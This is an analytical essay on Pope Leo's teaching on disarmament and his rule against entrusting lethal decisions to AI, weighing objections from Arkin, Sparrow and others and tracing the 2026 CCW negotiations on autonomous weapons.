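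The link between words and war is clearest in how people speak of an enemy. Leo describes politics that divides the world into "friend or foe" and lets each side see itself as a victim entitled to revenge. Such talk can make compromise look like treason, so a leader who has used it for years may find it hard to sign an agreement, even one that would serve the country. This claim is modest and believable, since it does not require that angry words cause wars by themselves.

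Maria Agnese Moro described the reverse process at the press conference on the message, saying "You can hate ghosts forever, but not people". The Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, killed her father, the former Italian prime minister Aldo Moro, in 1978. About thirty years later, a priest invited her to private meetings between victims of that period's violence and people who had taken part in it, some of them linked to her father's case. Mediators helped them speak without courtesy or excuses. She had thought of the pain as hers alone, and hearing the perpetrators describe theirs changed how she saw them.

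Pero Miličević, a Bosnian priest, also spoke. He was seven when soldiers attacked his village in 1993 and killed 39 people, including his father. He spent seven months in a prison camp with his mother and siblings, and twenty years later he returned to the site to make peace with what had happened. The two accounts are good evidence that people can give up hatred after terrible losses, but weaker evidence about disarmament, because in both cases the violence had stopped years before the reconciliation began.

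### The argument step by step

No pope sets out the whole argument in one place. Taken together, the texts support the following version of it.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| States arm because they fear one another | Empirical | States that arm mainly for conquest, profit or prestige |
| Cuts in weapons do not last if the fear remains | Empirical | Arms limits that hold for decades between hostile states |
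| Lasting disarmament therefore needs trust | An inference from the two claims above | Some other way to keep fear in check, such as inspections |
| People can learn to trust | Empirical, though Leo also calls peace a gift of God | Peace education that leaves conduct unchanged |
| Religions can teach them | Partly empirical, partly theological | For the empirical part, religious teaching that makes believers no less hostile |

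The claim about fear closely resembles the "security dilemma" in political science. A country that arms purely for defence may look to its neighbours as if it is preparing to attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. At the press conference, Tommaso Greco, a philosopher of law at the University of Pisa, described much the same cycle, in which mistrust feeds fear and fear drives rearmament.

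But Leo lists several motives besides fear in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Arms companies profit from conflict. Some militias and criminal networks live off war and do not want to win it. A leader may start a war to distract people from trouble at home. A government that wants its neighbour's land is an even harder case, because reassurance will not stop it and the neighbour has good reason to be afraid. The argument therefore works best when both rivals would prefer to be left alone.

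John XXIII gave no historical examples of arms cuts that failed because fear remained, but Leo offers some recent evidence. He notes that states are gradually dismantling the agreements that reduced nuclear arsenals. He also calls the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came into force in 2021, an important step that may stay "largely symbolic" because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. Both facts fit his argument, but neither proves that a lack of trust was the cause. Testing that would require a comparison with arms limits that survived between enemies.

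The step from fear to trust is the weakest part of the argument. States usually want inspections because they do not trust each other. If inspectors can count the missiles, a government can accept a limit while still distrusting its rival. John XXIII himself asked for mutual control, so he cannot have thought that trust had to come first. The most likely reading is that states need less trust when there are inspections, but still need some. A government must still let the inspectors in, and it can usually leave the treaty if its fear grows.

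Agreements may also produce trust. Later in *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII hopes that contact and negotiation will lead nations to recognise the ties between them. If he is right, diplomats may help change attitudes by negotiating while still suspicious of each other. Leo's repeated appeal to meet, talk and negotiate fits this view better than it fits a strict rule that hearts must change before treaties can work.

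In discussing how people learn to trust, Leo argues that those who have really met strangers and migrants find it much harder to imagine war. This may well be true of individuals, but governments decide how many weapons to buy. In a country where voters have little influence, a more peaceable public might change nothing. A change on only one side could also leave that side exposed. John XXIII guarded against this risk by asking all sides to reduce their weapons at the same time, but nobody can arrange for two populations to lose their fear together.

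Leo's case for religions rests on his belief that a message of peace lies at the heart of the great spiritual paths. He holds that anyone who uses God's name to justify war betrays God's true nature, and that fighting in the name of religion attacks religion itself. These are theological judgements about what religion ought to be. A list of religious wars would not refute them, because Leo would count those wars as betrayals of religion. He admits in the message that Christians have too often been complicit in such tragedies.

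Whether religious leaders can calm a conflict is an empirical question. Leo's example is Francis's dialogue with the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, who heads a leading centre of Sunni Muslim learning in Cairo. The dialogue shows that leaders of two religions can work together, but not that armies behaved differently as a result. Leo does not reserve the task for religions, since he writes that "right reason" also teaches people to look beyond blood and ethnicity. A reader with no religion can therefore accept most of the argument, but cannot share the source of Leo's confidence, which is his belief that God's grace is always at work in human hearts.

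### Whether the idea is too vague to act on

A defence minister who wanted to carry out integral disarmament would not know where to begin. A treaty can set missile limits and a deadline, but no one can measure how far a population has disarmed its heart. Czerny's description of the message as a meditation that "goes much deeper than policy or strategy" does little to solve this problem.

Both popes pair the appeal to hearts and minds with political measures. John XXIII asked for simultaneous arms cuts, a nuclear ban and mutual control in the paragraph just before the one about souls. Leo follows his own passage on hearts and religions with a warning that it "should in no way detract from the importance of the political dimension", then asks for diplomacy, mediation, respect for treaties and stronger international institutions. The healthy realism he describes in *Magnifica Humanitas* begins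 by identifying the interests, fears and power at stake, and its means include "credible institutions, verifiable guarantees, patient negotiations". In the November speech, he said only that agreements *alone* cannot achieve integral disarmament.

The objection still has some force against the other half of the programme. Leo tells believers, teachers and journalists what sort of change he wants, but he does not explain how to judge whether attitudes have changed enough for a weapons agreement to last. He also does not say what a country should do if its own people learn to trust and its rival's people do not. In practice, governments can act on the treaties while parishes, schools and other religious communities work on attitudes. Leo divided the work roughly this way in the autumn of 2026, when he first appealed to states, as Silverman reported, and then spoke to the Dicastery about education.

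## The Pope's case that machines may not make lethal decisions

Leo has also given governments a rule about machines that is much easier to apply than his appeal to hearts and minds. In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that it "is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". The reasoning around the rule is the fullest version of what he said in one sentence in November.

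The view that machines may not make lethal decisions predates Leo's papacy. Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two Vatican departments, repeated his words and his call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, then asked for a moratorium on developing them (The Catholic Herald, 2025). Leo has widened the rule and set conditions for using AI in war.

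### What it means to "disarm" AI

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's call to "disarm" AI covers more than a weapons ban, although he linked the two on 30 October, when he said in a single sentence that AI must be "disarmed" and asked states for steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. At the encyclical's launch on 25 May, he said he had chosen a strong word deliberately, and explained that AI must be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". In the same address, which appears in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026), he spoke of weapons that people can hardly govern, but also of algorithms that block access to healthcare, work or security because of prejudice in their data.

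Much of Leo's case depends on who controls AI and for what purpose. He writes that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. Maryann Cusimano Love, writing for the Arms Control Association, reads the encyclical as a call not to leave pivotal decisions to a technological elite. In October, according to Silverman, Leo called for shared standards, independent oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He also said that people must sometimes reject an application altogether, and that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control.

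Leo compared the task with nuclear disarmament and said that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. The comparison explains his aim well, since a person can oppose nuclear weapons and still support nuclear power. It is less useful for working out how to disarm AI. Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but anyone can copy a program, and an army can adapt software that finds survivors in rubble to find soldiers. The word "disarm" is also so broad that governments can choose which part of the appeal to honour. A state could pass strict rules on hiring software, announce that it was disarming AI, and continue buying drones that pick their own targets. The rule on lethal decisions is narrower, and Leo gives a separate argument for it.

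### The argument from moral judgment

Laid out in steps, the reasoning is short:

1. A decision to kill needs moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment needs conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. Machines have none of these.
4. Therefore nobody may entrust a decision to kill to a machine.

The second step closely follows Leo's own words. He writes in paragraph 198 that moral judgment is more than calculation because "it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He discusses what machines lack in paragraph 99. The Vatican note of 2025 had already said that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment" and concluded that only a human person can be morally responsible.

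The argument applies even if machines never make mistakes. A drone that decided whom to kill would break Leo's rule even if it never hit the wrong person, just as a judge who let a computer pass death sentences would fail in his duty even if every defendant were guilty.

In *Looking Back on the Spanish War* (1943), George Orwell recalls that while fighting in Spain he had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire because he recognised the man as a person, "visibly a fellow-creature". The laws of war allowed the shot, so even perfect compliance with them would not have stopped a machine from firing.

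Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reach a similar conclusion without theology in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates, and who obeys every rule. Many people would think it wrong to send him, though everyone he kills is a legitimate target. If reasons matter even when the targets are legitimate, it is also a problem to send a machine, which kills for no reason. The example gives the argument some support, but the machine may be more like a bullet than like the racist, because it has no reasons rather than bad ones.

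Leo's claim that machines lack a conscience is part of a religious view of people as made in God's image. Readers who do not share that view may want another reason to keep lethal decisions in human hands. Current AI models can competently discuss whether a strike would be proportionate, and some people think later models might deserve rights. In October, Leo gave a more practical reason, saying that machines are "tools, not persons" and that granting them legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to confront "a faceless entity". That reason applies even if nobody can settle whether a machine has an inner life. The cause also has support outside the Church. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that Buddhist and Muslim groups joined Christian ones in a 2023 interfaith statement calling for "urgent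 united action".

The most disputable step in Leo's argument is the claim that a decision to kill needs moral judgment, though it looks like the safest. People can exercise that judgment at several levels. Suppose a commander thinks hard about an armoured column, concludes that every tank in a certain valley is a lawful target, and launches drones to find them. She has made a moral judgment about the attack, but not about each tank and the people inside it. Leo's argument works only if she also owes the people in each tank a separate judgment. His phrase about recognising the other as a person suggests that he thinks she does.

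But gunners who shell a set of map coordinates do not recognise anyone either. Leo partly accepts this, since he writes that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict, which covers artillery, bombers and remotely piloted drones. To treat autonomous weapons as worse, he needs a further difference. One is that an officer who orders shelling chooses the place and time and can try to find out who is there, whereas no person knows where and when a drone that searches for hours will strike until it has done so. This difference is one of degree, because an officer who sends a drone to search one field for two minutes knows almost as much about where and when it will strike as one who orders shelling.

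Leo also objects to the effects he expects AI to have on war. He writes that it can only bring about conflict more quickly and make it more impersonal, "transforming defense into threat prediction" and reducing victims to data. An army that attacks people because a program predicts they will become dangerous is no longer responding to anything they have done. The American bishops develop this point in the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). They call reducing the risk to soldiers a laudable goal, but they fear that leaders will start wars more readily when they expect to lose fewer soldiers. These are predictions about how governments behave, and evidence could refute them without refuting the argument from moral judgment.

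### Conditions for using AI in war

Leo sets three criteria for judging a military use of AI: people must be able to identify who is responsible, there must be time for human judgment, and civilians must be protected. He also requires that decisions be traceable, that human control over lethal force be effective, and that states build a shared international framework. The USCCB describes this framework, from paragraph 200, as a way to curb the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure.

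Traceability requires records that let investigators find out, after a strike, which data the software used, what it recommended, who approved the attack and who could have stopped it. But a well-documented decision can still be a bad one. A log might show that an officer approved forty strikes in ten minutes, or one every fifteen seconds. Each decision would be traceable, but the log would also be strong evidence that he had no time to judge. Leo therefore needs the criterion about time as well.

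Leo goes further on human control than Francis, who objected to machines that choose to kill. In the passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, Leo writes that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". A process can be opaque even when a person is in charge of it, if that person approves a score but cannot find out what produced it. Leo also asks for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". "Self-aware" probably means that people must be conscious that they are deciding to kill. In October, Leo used the plainer word "informed".

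The international framework differs from the other requirements because no army can create it alone. If it were a strict condition for any military use of AI, one state could make every other state's use of it wrong by refusing to negotiate. The requirement makes more sense as a duty to work for common rules.

All these conditions assume that armies will keep using AI. Leo concedes that it can help protect civilians. A program could check a planned strike against a map of hospitals and warn the officer if one is within range of the blast. He also holds that instilling values in AI systems still matters, although in his view this does not give them a conscience. Likewise, a manufacturer should fit a safety catch to a rifle, but doing so does not make the rifle responsible for the shot. Under Leo's rule, engineers therefore still have work to do, but an officer may not leave the killing to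 a system, however well it is designed.

### Three systems under the rule

Suppose an army owns a drone that hunts people, a battery that shoots down rockets, and a program that ranks targets for an officer.

Leo's position clearly rules out a drone that circles a district, compares the people it sees with a profile of enemy fighters, and attacks whoever matches. The army could keep a full record of the flight and name the officer who launched it, which would help with responsibility, but no person would have judged that the particular man it killed should die. Better cameras or a profile that matched only men in uniform would not make the drone acceptable to him. His position also seems to rule out a drone that hunts tanks, because he objects to machines making "lethal" decisions and tanks normally have crews. Someone who objects only to machines that target human beings directly might allow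 the tank-hunting drone.

The rocket battery is a harder case. A rocket that travels 12 kilometres at 400 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds, and the radar needs some of that time to work out where it will land. If the crew leaves the battery in automatic mode, nobody judges each shot, so a strict reading of the criterion about time would rule the battery out. But the criterion about civilians counts strongly in its favour, since the battery may be the only thing that can stop the rocket from hitting a block of flats.

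The definitions do not settle whether the battery is acceptable either. The Vatican note defines lethal autonomous weapons broadly enough to include it. The USCCB speaks of systems that "kill people or destroy infrastructure targets", and a rocket in flight is neither a person nor infrastructure. The USCCB also excludes remotely piloted drones. Destroying a rocket is irreversible, but so is blowing a fuse, and Leo presumably does not want a human to have to approve that. "Lethal or otherwise irreversible" most likely means death or harm of comparable seriousness. On that reading, the battery is acceptable as long as it fires only at objects with nobody aboard.

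That condition can fail. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile, and its crew fired, killing both airmen. A commander who follows Leo's reasoning would have to treat the use of automatic mode as a decision that itself needs judgment. She would ask what else is flying that day and switch the mode off when friendly or civilian aircraft may be near. Leo does not say how small the risk to them must be.

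Leo's ban on opaque processes covers the ranking program when an officer approves each name in seconds, cannot see why the program scored it highly, and must justify any refusal to a superior. An army cannot then exempt the program from the rule on the grounds that it launches nothing.

Most real arrangements are probably less extreme. Leo sets no minimum time for review and no standard for how well the officer must understand the software. It is also unclear what he would think of an officer who carefully studies every name on the list but never sees the people the program left off. In that case, the program has shaped the officer's choice before he begins to judge. An army that wanted to comply would have to write these standards itself, and armies under pressure to strike quickly have a motive to set them low.

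### Arkin's claim that machines could behave better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, challenges this approach in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), arguing that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It does not panic or take revenge, it can combine information from many sensors, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

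Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Human judgment in war produces massacres as well as mercy like Orwell's. If people so often fail to recognise the other as a person, their ability to do so may seem an odd reason to let only humans make lethal decisions.

Critics used to argue that a computer could not tell a fighter from a civilian. That argument gets weaker as AI improves, and Leo does not rely on it. He should therefore admit that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, an army that refuses on principle to use it may let some people die who could have lived. Albert (2026) raises a related concern in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*. Albert receives the encyclical with reverence but concludes that democracies must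 be ready to use AI responsibly in war, with much stronger guardrails, to protect the same human dignity.

The best answer to Arkin is that an army can require both a soldier and a machine to approve a strike. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposed strikes on houses full of civilians, an officer would wrongly approve 100 and a machine 40. If both must approve, and their mistakes are independent, only 4 strikes would go ahead on average. Arkin's governor would fit Leo's rule in this role, since it could stop an attack but never order one.

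Their mistakes would overlap, because the same bad picture can fool both the person and the computer, and because people tend to trust a computer's answer. The gain would therefore be smaller than calculated, but it could still be large. The arrangement also fails when the enemy jams the radio link or the attack leaves no time for two opinions. Arkin's case is strongest in those situations.

Leo could also reply that machines may increase the number of strikes. If soldiers hit civilians in 10 of 100 strikes and machines in only 4 of 100, the machines would still do more harm if they made war so easy that the number of strikes rose to 300, because 12 of those would hit civilians. Whether AI has this effect is an empirical question, and Leo offers no evidence for his claim that it does. Arkin did not say that the machines were ready, and he later supported a moratorium on deploying them until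 they could meet the legal standards.

### Sparrow and the responsibility gap

Leo repeatedly stresses human responsibility when he speaks about military AI. On 14 May, the day before he signed the encyclical, he asked for more oversight of the technology "so that it does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026). The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow had based an argument on a similar worry in *Killer Robots* (2007). Philosophers call the problem a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

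Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible for the aircraft's attack. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could make such choices, and they did not control what it learned later. The commander ordered a lawful mission, and the more independent the aircraft is, the less fair it becomes to blame him for the attack. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

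Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that an army could close the gap by having a person of high enough rank accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A general who signed such a promise would at least have a reason to insist on careful testing. This might seem to meet Leo's demand for identifiable responsibility, but he also asks for effective control. If the general had no control over the attack itself, he would be taking the blame for a decision he did not make.

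In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the responsibility gap matters less than Sparrow thinks. They compare autonomous weapons with other engineering. A bridge that meets a proper safety standard may still collapse on very rare occasions, and perhaps nobody is to blame if everyone did their job. People accept this as long as the standard distributes the risks fairly. An autonomous weapon could meet such a standard too, especially if it put civilians at less risk than soldiers would.

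This is a strong reply to Sparrow, because armies already use missiles that sometimes go astray through nobody's fault. It is a weaker reply to Leo, because a bridge that collapses has malfunctioned, whereas an autonomous weapon selects a person to kill when it is working as intended. Even if a court could always find someone to blame afterwards, Leo would still object that nobody had judged beforehand whether that person should die.

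Michael Robillard's objection in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) is broader because it also applies to the argument from moral judgment. He argues that if a machine does not make genuine decisions, its "decisions" are really those of the people who designed and deployed it, so there is no gap in responsibility. If it does make genuine decisions, critics have to explain why it is not a moral agent that can bear responsibility itself. Leo is open to this objection because he calls machines tools but also warns against entrusting decisions to them.

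The Pope can accept that machines don't make decisions and still keep his rule against leaving lethal decisions to them. If a commander tosses a coin to settle whether to shell a village, the coin is not an agent, but the commander is to blame for letting people live or die without anyone judging whether they should.

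## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Papal teaching does not bind governments, so an army that ignores Leo's rule on lethal decisions may break no law. A treaty would bind every state that joined it. Supporters of a treaty include UN Secretary-General António Guterres and a large group of states in which Austria, Brazil and Ireland are prominent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also support one. The Holy See has argued for a treaty alongside them for years.

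### Why supporters want new law

International humanitarian law already covers every weapon. Attackers must tell civilians from fighters and call off an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. But the law does not specify how much a commander must know about what a machine will hit, or how long the machine may search. One army might decide that a commander who sends a drone over a district for six hours has made the judgment the law requires, while another might allow only six minutes. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A treaty would give armies, manufacturers and courts one standard.

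Supporters also argue that a ban is easiest to achieve before armies depend on a weapon. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. By contrast, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In their joint appeal in August, which Silverman quoted, Guterres and Spoljaric said the gap between technology and regulation had widened.

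A treaty could also help governments that would give up these weapons if their rivals did. An army that gives them up alone may lose to one that keeps them. Under a treaty, each government can make its promise conditional on the others making theirs, much as John XXIII wanted all sides to cut their stockpiles together. This works only if governments can tell when another cheats, which is harder with software than with missiles.

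The Holy See also warned the November conference of a danger that no single army can remove. In a paper quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it said that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms" on opposing sides could cause rapid escalation. A milder example occurred in May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive American share prices down steeply and back up again in about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but two armies at war have no such arrangement.

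### Bans for some weapons, limits for the rest

Most supporters want a "two-tier" treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC published the best-known version in 2021.

The treaty would ban weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand and predict, such as a drone that keeps learning after launch and changes what it treats as a target. No commander can really control such a drone, however carefully she plans the attack.

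The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, for both ethical and practical reasons. Unlike a tank, a soldier can surrender or be wounded too badly to fight, and from that moment it is illegal to attack him. A machine that matches people to a profile would have to detect that change every time.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes four kinds of limit:

- on targets, so that a weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles
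- on the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- on the setting, so that armies use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off in time

A hypothetical example shows why area and duration matter. Suppose a drone searches for missile launchers, and its software mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If the drone searches a small area for a few minutes and scans 20 civilian lorries, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 2%. If it searches a whole province for a day and scans 3,000, the chance is about 95%, assuming that the errors are independent. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from the commander's choice of area and duration, which a treaty can regulate.

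The two-tier proposal is less strict than Leo's rule in *Magnifica Humanitas*. It would allow, within limits, a drone that targets tanks, even with people inside them. It would also not restrict most decision-support systems, because a person formally approves each target.

### The text states have already agreed

The CCW parties first took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) followed. Between 2024 and 2026 it met for 30 days under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch to write the "elements" of a possible instrument (an agreement of any legal kind). The group adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

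GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The September version excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the official documents. The text therefore does not cover a drone that steers itself into a truck its pilot has picked, and it does not seem to cover cases in which an officer approves a computer's list of targets at a glance.

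The central requirement is "control and human judgment". States are to keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and the experts agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. States are also to set suitable limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation, and to make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They are to guard against bias in data and against people's tendency to trust machines too much.

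These measures resemble the regulatory half of the two-tier proposal. The proposed bans made less progress. Brazil complained in September that the group had removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in every earlier draft, and had weakened the language on prohibitions. Traceability is also one of Leo's conditions. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded last-minute changes. The ICRC concluded that the experts had failed to agree on what any new ban should contain and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law.

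France was more positive and found "clear prohibitions" in the same text. Both views are possible, because the text still distinguishes weapons that are illegal from weapons that need limits, but it bans nothing that was not already illegal. Even "control" can be read loosely, since Italy explained that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". A commander who set a drone's search area in the morning might claim indirect control over whatever it hit that afternoon.

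### What the Holy See has asked for

The Holy See pressed for a ban well before Leo became pope. In 2018 its representative in Geneva, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, told a UN conference it was "an imperative duty to act promptly", The Catholic Herald reported.

The Holy See's diplomats developed the idea in a working paper on turning ethical concerns into rules, written for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024) lists the paper as CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. That year the Holy See also proposed an international organisation for AI to oversee the development of such systems.

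In a 2024 statement, the Holy See described growing public concern as a "conscience publique" (public conscience) that states could not ignore. The phrase echoes the Martens clause, an 1899 rule that people in war keep the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience" even where no treaty covers their case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal, so it is a stronger argument for writing a treaty than for relying on the clause instead.

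Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. On 22 May 2025 the Holy See told the UN in New York that it "strongly supports" a binding ban by that date (Holy See 2025). In February 2026 its representative at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, repeated the call for an interim moratorium on developing and using these weapons (Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026)).

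The fullest recent statement of this case is the Holy See's working paper for the November conference, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See asked for an immediate moratorium during negotiations and then a binding two-tier instrument. It also revived the 2021 idea of an AI organisation and cited *Magnifica Humanitas*. It argued that distinguishing civilians from fighters and weighing whether harm is proportionate require human virtues that no machine can replace.

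The Holy See's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". This goes further than the bans proposed by the ICRC. The law of armed conflict lets a commander attack an arms depot even if she expects the blast to kill a passer-by, as long as the harm is not excessive. Read literally, the Holy See's wording would forbid using an autonomous weapon for that attack, even where a missile aimed by a person would be legal. The wording reflects its view that only a human being can weigh such a death, but states that might accept the ICRC's bans could well reject this one.

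A moratorium would stop armies from stockpiling autonomous weapons while diplomats negotiate. It would be easy for states that have no such weapons and hard for those that do, and the Holy See has no way to enforce it.

### How many states want a treaty

Supporters have published several counts of the states on their side. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). On 22 October 2026, a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots announced a total of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These figures do not show that support doubled in a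 year, because it is easier for a state to favour a binding instrument in principle than to sign a joint demand about dates and mandates.

Votes in the UN General Assembly are larger. Its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. In 2025, 156 states backed a draft there that became resolution 80/57, in which the Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

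The committee's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023, had already won 164 votes, including that of the United States. The number of supporters has barely changed since then, but their request has become much firmer, and the United States has changed sides. Such resolutions are not binding, and the 163 states voted for negotiating an instrument, which need not be a treaty. About a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW.

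### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Under the consensus rule, any of the CCW's 128 parties can stop a decision, and Russia used this power on the first day to block the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working.

Three proposals for the next stage of work were circulating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol, the CCW's term for an added treaty on one kind of weapon, within a year. A compromise giving negotiators until 2028 had clear majority support early in the week, according to Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group that favours a treaty. The United States proposed a non-binding document, which it thought states could put into practice sooner and revise more easily.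 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals and the result as follows.

| | What experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

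Midway through the week, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. But by Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the compromise. On Friday negotiators tried a "framework protocol", though few delegates seemed to know what that was. The conference was due to end that day, but The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks had run over and that a non-binding deal was under consideration.

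During the night the majority made a series of concessions. The protocol became an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which Russia reportedly objected to. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The talks ended just before five on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which again relied on the Guardian.

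In its official final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the conference told the expert group to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry out that law. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report in 2028. The conference also endorsed the September elements.

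Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it negatively. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the size of the majority for negotiations sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate".

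The optimists have a point, because the new mandate requires a complete document instead of only the elements required by the old one. But the majority gained no new power over governments that refuse. In 2028 the experts can recommend a protocol only if Russia and the United States agree, and those two governments can then block its adoption.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

States have gone outside the CCW to ban weapons before. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. That October, Canada invited governments to write a ban elsewhere, and they signed one in Ottawa in December 1997. In November 2006 a CCW conference refused to open talks on a treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Norway started a separate process three months later, and states adopted a ban in May 2008. Each treaty took little more than a year,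 because only willing states took part and no outsider could veto the text.

Alternatively, the General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Panama raised a third option in September. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. That might get around a refusal to start talks, but the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus.

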